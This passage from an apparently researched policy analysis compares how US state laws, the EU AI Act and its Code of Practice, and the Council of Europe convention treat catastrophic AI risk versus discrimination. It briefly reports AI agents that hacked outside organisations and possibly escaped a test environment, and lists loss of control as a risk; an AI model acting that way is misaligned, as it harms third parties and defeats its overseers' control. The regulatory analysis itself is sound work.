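SB 53 and the RAISE Act belong to a separate category of laws, those that require companies to disclose information. The order told the Commerce Department to identify disclosure requirements that violate the Constitution, including its protection of free speech. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. A Justice Department task force can challenge either kind of law in court, and states with "onerous" AI laws can lose some federal broadband money.

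The claim about false results has some merit when a model predicts a fact. If a lender's model correctly predicted that members of one group would repay less often, requiring equal approval rates could make its decisions less accurate. The claim is weaker for the hypothetical fraud tool, where removing a misleading postcode could correct false results. Colorado's original law also required reasonable care rather than equal outcomes.

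An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on courts, regulators and Congress. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026. Later that month, the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

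Colorado replaced the law five weeks after xAI sued. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but legislators had begun trying to weaken the law months before the federal order, so federal policy cannot fully explain the change.

The Justice Department has also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the ban, and xAI has appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. The ruling therefore does little to settle whether such a ban is constitutional, but it leaves in place a state law against the same abuse that the EU has now prohibited.

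Both cases concern laws that protect individuals, not catastrophe statutes. The FTC's work has followed the same pattern. In 2026 it proposed a policy against AI companies distorting outputs towards undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). News From The States reports that the proposal mentions Colorado's original law.

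In Congress, state laws on catastrophic risk have been more exposed to federal preemption than those on discrimination. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act better than a rule on how employers use AI. The draft would move regulation of catastrophic risk to the federal level, while Trump's order seeks to remove duties like Colorado's without replacing them with federal ones. Congress has not passed the draft, and state laws remain in force.

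### Who passed and supported both kinds of law

The Illinois legislature has passed both kinds of law. Besides its employment rule, it has enacted a frontier AI law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a Washington think tank. California comes close, as its legislature passed SB 53 and regulations in force since October 2025 apply the state's older employment discrimination law to automated decisions.

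None of these states gave up protection against discrimination in exchange for a law on catastrophic risk. Colorado removed its duty to prevent discrimination without adding a duty on dangerous models, and SB 53 did not change existing civil rights law. Nationally, however, Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state legislators have retreated from holding developers accountable for bias but continue to pursue rules on catastrophic risk, chatbots for children and employers' use of AI.

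The laws on catastrophic risk and on discrimination share only some of their supporters. California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists three sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Encode has worked on both subjects, having begun in 2020 as a student campaign against a plan to replace cash bail in California with algorithmic risk scores. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also names the Service Employees International Union as a supporter, alongside several groups that fear AI could "go rogue". In Colorado, consumer and privacy advocates such as EPIC defended the original duties. These records show that some groups care about both subjects, but not that a single coalition campaigned for both laws.

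The opposition each bill faced may explain more about which duties survived. Governors in all three states obtained weaker versions of ambitious bills, but California and New York kept the central duties on catastrophic risk while Colorado abandoned its duty on discrimination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main burdens on a few rich developers, and according to AGORA's text of SB 53, the major ones had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Colorado's law would have applied to banks, hospitals, schools and employers, many of which had never assessed their software for bias and had a reason to object.

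## The dispute over fundamental rights in the EU's rules for general-purpose models

Illinois deals with discrimination and catastrophic risk in separate laws. The EU put both into one definition, which determines which risks developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must look for. The definition mentions fundamental rights, but lawyers, campaigners and the experts who wrote the detailed rules disagree about whether a developer that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons must also test it for discrimination.

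### How the Act defines systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, analyse the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. A risk is systemic only if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
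- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights are secondary in this structure. Harm to rights counts only as one way a risk can affect the market, and only if the risk is also specific to the most advanced models. A developer who wanted to leave out discrimination could argue that it failed either condition.

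Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, makes that harder. It mentions harmful bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies", and harm to privacy, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. It also describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.

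The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact. In July 2025 CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the category. Their providers have four main duties under Article 55:

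1. Evaluate the model in order to identify and reduce systemic risks.
2. Assess and mitigate those risks.
3. Track and report serious incidents.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack and theft.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A provider might therefore have to report that its model had caused unlawful discrimination, even if the provider did not have to check for that risk before release.

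### The Code of Practice and its third draft

Article 55 doesn't explain how to assess a systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice that would. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to CSET, regulators will presume that companies following it comply with the Act. The Code's list of compulsory risks therefore largely determines what the biggest developers test for.

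The first two drafts, from November and December 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The third, from March 2025, moved it to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", which also listed privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list.

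The move changed what a developer had to do. For each compulsory risk, it had to define levels of danger and identify one it would treat as unacceptable. It had to consider an optional risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable, and assess it further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors only had to examine the risks the developer had selected, so they would not cover those it had left out.

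The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They listed the AI Act's own rules on systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group with offices in Washington and Brussels, quotes this list in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

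This division of labour is defensible because bias can enter a CV-screening tool through parts that the model's developer does not control, such as the employer's instructions. A test of the model alone could miss bias that the tool introduces, or find bias that the tool corrects.

### CDT's reply, law by law

CDT's first objection is that the AI Act's own rights safeguards mostly apply to systems rather than models. A chatbot built on a model with systemic risk may not be a high-risk system, in which case those safeguards do not apply to it. Even for a high-risk system, Article 9 covers only risks that the system's developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and few such developers can retrain another company's model. CDT also argues that the Act's duty to examine data for bias helps only if the company that made the model also provides the high-risk system.

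Suppose 300 companies build hiring tools on one model that tends to rank women lower. Each company would have to find the same fault itself, and the third draft gave them little information about the training data. The model's developer could test for the fault once and might be able to remove it for everyone, though the companies would still need to test their own products.

The GDPR regulates personal data, including some of the data used to train models. In 2024, the EU's data protection authorities published an opinion on when the regulation applies to a model. They left this to be decided case by case and described possible safeguards without requiring any. CDT wanted the Code to make these safeguards standard practice. A rule on personal data would also do little about a bias toward men that a model had learned from millions of ordinary sentences.

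The Digital Services Act requires companies to assess risks to fundamental rights only for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not cover a developer that only supplies a model to other companies. CDT also cites an analysis of the first published assessments, which found that platforms focused more on what users post than on the design of their own services.

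The Commission's use of the Digital Services Act against X over sexual images generated by Grok partly supports both sides. The drafters were right that the Act can deal with a rights abuse involving generative AI. But the Act applied because Grok was part of a very large platform, and it would not have covered the same model sold to a hospital or a recruitment agency.

CDT finds the Digital Markets Act the least relevant. The act imposes duties on the core platform services of companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, and not every major model developer is a gatekeeper. It does not require gatekeepers to assess risks to fundamental rights.

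CDT is persuasive about what each law leaves out. The drafters could answer that the laws work together, because hiring, lending and public benefits are all high-risk uses and data protection law covers many of the remaining cases. But even together, the laws give nobody a clear duty to test the model itself for discrimination before other companies build on it.

CDT also argued that the draft departed from international practice, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which discusses privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. This argument was never decisive, because the report does not use "systemic" in the Act's sense, and it is weaker now that the 2026 edition has dropped the sections on both topics.

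### The letter of March 2025

Later that month, campaigners and researchers sent a letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*, to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others supported it. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which also work on the dangers of advanced AI, signed it too, so some groups concerned about catastrophe were on the same side as rights campaigners.

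The letter's signatories also answered two other arguments for the third draft. One was that the Code should resemble developers' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easier. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination. If the EU copied these frameworks, the companies' earlier choices would determine what the law required of them.

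The other argument was that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models. The signatories pointed out that the Act requires developers to assess all systemic risks, even if other companies have duties concerning the same harm. They also argued that pre-training and fine-tuning, which both take place at the model stage, can create risks to rights.

According to the letter, politicians who had negotiated the Act for the Spanish presidency and the European Parliament had also written to the Commission on 25 March to reject the narrow reading of systemic risk. They said such risks were already significant because of their reach or foreseeable effects and needed no further restriction based on severity. A court would give more weight to the Act's text, which includes the word "specific", than to the negotiators' later account of what they meant.

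The signatories suspected that the chairs were under great pressure to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. The drafters wanted the Code to be easy for companies to follow, but that does not show that they abandoned an interpretation of the law that they believed was correct.

### The route in the final Code

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. Its longest part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, drops the separate compulsory and optional lists but keeps much of the difference between them.

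Appendix 1.1 contains five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. Appendix 1.4 contains four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must treat as systemic:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents.
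- Loss of control over a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

This second list mentions fundamental rights only in its entry on manipulation, which says that manipulation could undermine them and exploit people based on protected characteristics. That entry could cover a model that manipulated elderly voters through personalised lies, but it would not cover one that gave older applicants lower scores for the same CV, because the scoring would not be aimed at changing anyone's behaviour or beliefs.

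Measure 2.1 provides another way for discrimination to become a systemic risk:

1. The developer compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and be systemic, drawing on the five types and their examples. Non-discrimination is one of the examples, so the developer cannot simply ignore it.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, affect the Union market and be able to spread through the value chain. Possible sources include "discriminatory bias" and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious breaches of fundamental rights.
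3. It decides which risks are systemic.

If the developer decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and withhold the model until the risk is acceptable. It may also consult the public, including vulnerable groups. The developer must define measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, for the four specified risks, but it can choose different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. That flexibility would suit discrimination, because a model doesn't become discriminatory by reaching a particular level of capability.

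If the developer decides in step 3 that discrimination is not a systemic risk, the Code does not require the developer to assess it further. The Code does not allow that conclusion about biological weapons, so the burden of argument differs for the two harms even though the Code recognises both.

The Future of Life Institute also publishes a statement by the chairs, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the training threshold and asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities. This suggests the chairs would set a high bar in step 3.

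The European Commission, which enforces the rules, has described them more broadly. Its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four specified risks as examples of large-scale harm that providers must address. An announcement cannot change the definition or the Code, but the Commission might not agree with a developer that dismissed rights in a single sentence.

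### A biological weapon and a biased model

Whether discrimination can pass step 3 depends largely on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues show can have three meanings. They produce different results for the two harms:

| What "specific" would require | Help with a biological weapon | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Not systemic, because older models can also give some help | Not systemic, because older models also discriminate |
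| The risk is much greater in the most advanced models | Systemic if they help an attacker much more than older models do | Depends on disputed evidence |
| The risk comes from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it | Systemic | Systemic |

Hacker and colleagues reject the meaning in the top row because it would exclude too much, including some dangers that the Code requires providers to assess. They would prefer the broad meaning in the bottom row, but they conclude that the law supports the middle one. Under the Act's definition, risk is a matter of degree, and Recital 110 describes systemic risk as growing with a model's capabilities. The Act also identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the ability to write ordinary text were enough to qualify.

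For the weapon, a developer would need to compare its new model with older ones. The AI Security Institute's study of non-experts' laboratory plans would not settle the matter, because it compared frontier models with the internet. Suppose 10% of novices could write a feasible plan with an older model and 30% could with the new one. The increase would probably make the risk specific to the new model. If the figures were 30% and 31%, the danger would be just as high in absolute terms, but it would no longer be specific to the frontier. (These percentages are invented.)

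Read literally, the definition could therefore excuse developers from assessing a grave danger once that danger had become common. The Code prevents this by requiring its signatories to assess CBRN risk, whether or not they can prove that the risk is specific.

The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite Anthropic research which found that training with human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models. Other studies found that implicit bias increased with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. CDT cites work on African American English in which discrimination increased along with a capability: larger models understood the dialect better but became more prejudiced against its speakers.

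Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify. Besides the evidence of persistent bias, they argue that people use advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so that the same bias does more damage. An invented case shows how much depends on this argument:

| | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications screened each year | 1 million | 10 million |
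| Wrongly rejected because of bias | 2% | 1% |
| People harmed each year | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Each applicant is less likely to suffer discrimination with the new model, but five times as many people suffer it overall. If reach counts towards specificity, the new model poses a much greater risk, but if only capabilities count, its developer could say that the increase came from sales.

The Code gives the developer some support, because it treats a connection with high-impact capabilities as essential to a systemic risk and wide reach as only a contributing characteristic. But employers may have chosen the new model because it was more capable, and Recital 110 refers to both capabilities and reach. The argument for including discrimination is plausible, but a developer that disputed it might still win.

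The condition about the Union market creates a further difficulty. An epidemic would obviously disrupt the market by closing businesses and killing workers. Discrimination also has economic effects, because biased hiring keeps people out of the jobs they would do best and biased credit scoring deprives them of capital. Hacker and colleagues think no one should have to express harm to human dignity as lost output. They would interpret "Union market" as a market that EU law has built partly from fundamental rights, so a serious breach of those rights could itself affect the market. But the term can also have a narrower, commercial meaning, which fits the Act's legal basis in internal market law.

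Discrimination meets the remaining condition, that the risk can spread through the value chain, more easily than a biological weapon does. When 300 companies build hiring tools on a biased model, the bias can spread to all of them. A group with access to a single chatbot could start an epidemic, but the disease would then spread through human contact. The weapon could still meet the condition, because the dangerous knowledge would be available in any product that used the model without adequate safeguards.

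Hacker and colleagues propose separating what makes a risk systemic from which companies should have to assess it, two questions that the Act combines. They would remove the market condition and the link to the most advanced models from the definition, then use explicit thresholds, such as computing power, benchmark scores or company size, to limit which companies have to assess the risk. Legislators could still exempt small firms without implying that their models pose no systemic risk. At present a model can leave the category just because competitors have improved, as it can under Britain's definition of frontier AI. Image models far from the frontier have also produced sexual images of people without their consent, a harm that a definition based on the most advanced capabilities can easily miss.

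A wider definition would also make developers' duties less predictable. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that this was a concern during negotiations over the Code. A company can prepare for four named dangers more easily than for every large-scale harm to any right in the EU Charter.

### What signatories have assessed

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any signatory has treated a rights risk as systemic. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information, and they need not publish anything about a model that is no more dangerous than models already assessed. CSET criticised these rules in July 2025 for greatly reducing public scrutiny.

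Most company frameworks that existed before the Code omitted rights, so there is little reason to expect many rights assessments. Mentioning bias in published safety tests would not be enough to show that a company had changed its approach, because developers often measure bias for other reasons. Under the Code, they would also have to decide that bias was a systemic risk, set criteria for accepting it and be prepared to hold back a model that failed.

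The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, should be able to see more, because signatories must send it their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model, including documentation of how they identified risks. It could compare companies' reasons for including or excluding discrimination. If one developer decided that the risk was systemic and another with a similar model did not, the Office would have good grounds to question the second decision.

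Companies that do not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. Meta, which said in 2025 that it would not sign, would not have to follow Measure 2.1, but it would still have to assess every risk that met the Act's definition, including any such risk to fundamental rights. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to EUbusiness, models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

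The European Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. However, the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical discussions with companies as the preferred first step, with the stronger powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

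The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the subjects included protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, and monitoring how people use a model after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not mention discrimination or privacy, although the questions about Article 55 may have touched on them.

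The next known cases also concerned security. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The incidents were urgent, and cyber attacks and loss of control are both specified risks, so the Office had good reason to start with them. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff in July. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit.

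People who suffer discrimination have limited means of complaining to the Office. Anyone can use its complaint tool to report the provider of an AI system that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as the underlying model. But a woman rejected by an independent company's CV-screening tool could not report that tool this way. The company could report the model's developer through a separate channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, but it would first have to find out that the model was at fault.

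CDT now has an official channel for its view. In November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, deputy director of CDT Europe, as one of the forum's two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The forum can advise the Commission but cannot make it open a case.

The 2026 amendments have also weakened the drafters' reason for leaving discrimination to other rules. When they pointed to the Act's chapters on AI systems in March 2025, the main high-risk duties were due in August 2026, on the same day as the Commission's new powers over models. Those duties will now start sixteen months later. For a hiring tool built on a new general-purpose model, the Act divides responsibility for finding discrimination as follows:

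| Organisation | Must it look for discrimination under the AI Act? | When can authorities enforce this? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model with systemic risk | Only if the risk meets the definition of systemic risk | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Company that sells the hiring tool | Yes, under Article 9 | From 2 December 2027 |
| City council that uses it | Yes, under Article 27 | From 2 December 2027 |
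| Supermarket that uses it | No impact assessment required | Not applicable |

By contrast, the developer's duty to assess whether its model could help with a biological weapon is already enforceable. The drafters could not have relied on a delay that the EU had not yet agreed. Equality and data protection law also still apply to employers during the delay. But until December 2027, the Act's only enforceable duty to look for discrimination in such a tool before anyone uses it falls on the model's developer, which may be able to argue that it need not comply.

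## How far legal mandates explain the difference

The EU could put weapons and discrimination into one definition because its treaties let it regulate a market where companies sell every kind of AI. Most other bodies have narrower powers, and a lawyer might say that they hardly chose how to frame risk. A human rights organisation with no authority over military matters will write about benefit claims and facial recognition. Government scientists who cannot give orders will measure what models can do, because measurement is their only tool. On this view, welfare and security officials focus on different risks because their jobs differ, and neither has the better idea of risk.

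### What each body may lawfully do

The Council of Europe's *Statute*, its founding treaty, tasks the organisation with maintaining and further realising human rights. Article 1(d) excludes national defence from its scope. This limit mattered as early as 1950, when Winston Churchill used the organisation's assembly to call for a European army and the Committee of Ministers replied that it could not take decisions on defence, as Forde (2021) recounts on the blog Strasbourg Observers.

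The European Union (EU) has only the powers that its member states have given it. Most of its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely. The Act's recitals explain that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that differing rules could fragment the market. For a few restrictions on the police, including those on facial recognition, the EU also relied on Article 16 TFEU, its power over personal data. It has no comparable power over national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) leaves to the member states alone.

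Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department and has no statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A year later the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the AI Security Institute had world-class technical skills but depended on companies' cooperation and had little connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

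In the United States, NIST develops measurements and standards, and its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. NIST's testing centre also examines models under voluntary agreements.

None of these powers would help someone harmed by a model. If the AI Security Institute found during a test that a chatbot was revealing patients' medical records, it could warn the developer and publish the finding, but it could not order the developer to delete the data or compensate the patients. For that, the patients would have to go to the data protection regulator or a court.

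### Who escapes the rights-centred rules

The Council of Europe convention has three exemptions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence, using wording from the Council's Statute. Article 3(2) lets a state leave out activities that protect its national security interests, even when a private contractor carries them out. Article 3(3) exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. The convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

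The AI Act has similar exclusions. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This second exclusion probably explains some of the doubt about whether the Act covers AI agents that escaped from a test environment.

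Suppose a company sells a program that uses phone and travel records to rank people as possible threats. Once the convention is in force, the rules in a European state that has joined it would depend on the customer:

| Customer and use | Council of Europe convention | AI Act | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, to find a burglary gang | Applies | Applies | Applies |
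| Intelligence service, to find terrorists | The state may leave it out | Does not apply to this use | Applies |
| Army, to choose targets | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies in principle, but states often dispute its reach abroad |

A man whom the intelligence service wrongly flagged could still bring a human rights case, though he might never learn that a program had ranked him. He would also lose the benefit of duties that might help him win, such as the duties to document the system, assess its risks in advance and give him enough information to contest a decision.

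The EU could not fill this gap when it joined the convention. A text on the accession, published by EU Monitor, describes the AI Act as the main EU law for implementing the convention and notes that both exclude national security.

### The objection to the convention's exemptions

On 5 March 2024, shortly before the negotiations ended, more than 90 organisations and many academics asked the governments to make the convention cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The signatories of AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) included Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and EUROMIL, a European federation of military associations and trade unions. In a press release, AlgorithmWatch warned that "national security" was vague enough to cover facial recognition in public places,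 border control and the scanning of social media profiles.

The most detailed legal argument came from the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023) points out that human rights treaties already deal with national security by allowing states to restrict certain rights, provided each restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. Under an exemption, a state need not justify itself case by case.

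The governments answer in the Council of Europe's explanatory report that security activities must still comply with international human rights law, including the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, and the defence clause does not exempt armies from international law.

CINGO had anticipated part of this answer, arguing that the European Convention on Human Rights could not be a safety net for the whole treaty because the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-European states are not bound by it. The governments can reply that those three are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has similar tests. But neither the United States nor Japan allows individuals to complain to the UN Human Rights Committee.

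The governments are right that the security exemption does not legalise any abuse, but it does remove the convention's procedures, which are its main contribution because it creates no new rights. Ævarsdóttir (2024) notes in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, her report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, that states must report on how they deal with private companies but not on how they use the exemption.

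### Whether the mandates required the exemptions

The Statute explains the defence exemption well, but it does not mention national security. Ævarsdóttir argues that the Council of Europe's powers are not limited in that area, citing its updated data protection convention, which covers data processing for national security with some exceptions. She also rejects the complete exclusion of defence, because human rights treaties apply to military activities and the Assembly has already adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons.

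The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave negotiators four alternative clauses on national security. Under one of them, a state could restrict the treaty only where its activities were "necessary to protect essential national security interests". The adopted text requires only that the activities be "related to" protecting national security interests, which need not be essential. Three of the four clauses also used "if" to make compliance with international law a condition, whereas the adopted text uses the arguably weaker "with the understanding that". The Statute did not change during the negotiations, so it cannot explain why the governments preferred the looser wording.

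The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's opinion of 18 April, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), proposed deleting Article 3(4), which exempts national defence, and applying a necessity test to both security and defence. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with both exemptions intact.

The Statute did not force the Council of Europe to leave catastrophic misuse out of its AI work. The organisation has produced treaties on cybercrime and on preventing terrorism, so it could have proposed one on AI models that help criminals attack power stations or make pathogens. The negotiating committee had a narrower task because the Committee of Ministers had told it to base the treaty on standards of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments had written that mandate for this project and could have written a different one.

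The EU's exclusion has a firmer legal basis in Article 4(2) TEU, although the AI Act may go further than that article requires. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, who signed the open letter, argues this in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself. For example, if a government makes telephone companies keep customers' data for its intelligence service, EU law applies to the companies. The AI Act excludes national security uses "regardless of the type of entity", so it also excludes national security work done by private contractors.

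Political pressure helps explain the difference. According to Agence Europe, the member states' negotiating position of November 2022 included the exemptions because some governments wanted them. The Court could still narrow the exclusion if someone brought a case. For now, Vogiatzoglou expects the exclusion to have limited practical effect, because data protection law often still applies and few companies would profit from building a separate system only for intelligence agencies.

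Legal mandates explain the research exemptions even less well. The EU justifies its exemption by citing the freedom of science and the wish not to hold back innovation, and does not suggest that it lacks the power to regulate laboratories.

### New priorities under the same powers

In 2025 the British and American institutes both received new names and new published priorities without any new legislation, which suggests that legal powers did not determine how they classified risk. Peter Kyle removed bias from the British institute's remit by letter, and the institute had no power to compel companies either before or after the change.

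A mandate includes a body's purposes as well as its powers, and Kyle gave the institute a new purpose, so a defender of the mandate explanation could argue that it still holds. But the explanation is then almost empty, because it shows only that the institute adopted a security framing when a minister told it to and leaves open why he did.

The American case is harder to explain by legal mandates because NIST's statutory duties include work on bias. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to support the development of standards for testing AI training data and applications for bias. That duty was still in force when Howard Lutnick turned the safety institute inside NIST into a centre focused on national security. NIST can meet the duty through its other staff, so the centre's priorities do not break the law. But someone who knew only NIST's statutory duties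 would have expected the centre to address bias.

Both institutes test models by agreement and publish advice because their legal powers allow little else. But they could have tested for discrimination in the same way, by asking a developer for access and comparing a model's answers about people from different groups.

### Two framings on one legal basis

Article 114, a treaty article on which the AI Act rests, does not favour either framing. It lets the EU remove obstacles to trade between member states, so it supports both the Act's list of high-risk uses and its rules on systemic risk. If France and Poland had different rules for hiring software, or for models that could help someone make a weapon, a company would struggle to sell one product in both countries. This counts against the mandate explanation, for which the AI Act should be a favourable case because the EU has to name the treaty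 articles on which each law rests.

The reservation of national security did not stop the EU from addressing catastrophic risk either. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice described terrorism as a threat to national security. The AI Act nevertheless requires developers to assess risks to "public security", which the Court and EU legislation define in terms similar to national security. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific a threat is. As Vogiatzoglou observes, EU law already regulates terrorism and cyber attacks, although they can concern both kinds of security. The EU can therefore require a company to check whether its model would help terrorists, but it cannot use the Act to regulate an intelligence service that uses the same model to find terrorists.

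The Act's history supports the same conclusion. The Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators developed them during the negotiations, and the subject became far more prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU's treaties did not change during that time, nor had they changed by July 2026, when the EU added its bans on AI-made sexual images.

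The EU's legal basis affected how legislators wrote the rules. Most duties begin when a company puts a product on the market, and the definition of systemic risk includes a condition about the Union market that a human rights body would not have needed. The EU's mandate therefore made it harder, though not impossible, to fit discrimination into the definition.

### A security scheme in a state bound by rights treaties

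Human rights treaties do not necessarily lead governments to adopt rights-centred AI schemes. The United Kingdom and Norway are both parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Norway has declared that it will apply the duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention directly to companies. Britain has made no such declaration, and its best-known AI body focuses on dangerous capabilities.

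Human rights treaties usually let states choose how to protect rights, so both approaches can be lawful. British ministers can say that the Equality Act and data protection law already protect people from unfair decisions, which leaves a specialist institute free to work on newer dangers. The right to life also gives them a reason to test whether a model could help someone cause an epidemic. The treaties would count against the British approach only if the general laws left people without adequate protection, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights believes they do in some cases.

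Leaving the EU affected Britain's choice more than either treaty did. As a member state, Britain would have had to apply the AI Act's lists of uses. Leaving freed ministers to build a different scheme, but it does not explain why they chose a security scheme over a British version of the lists.

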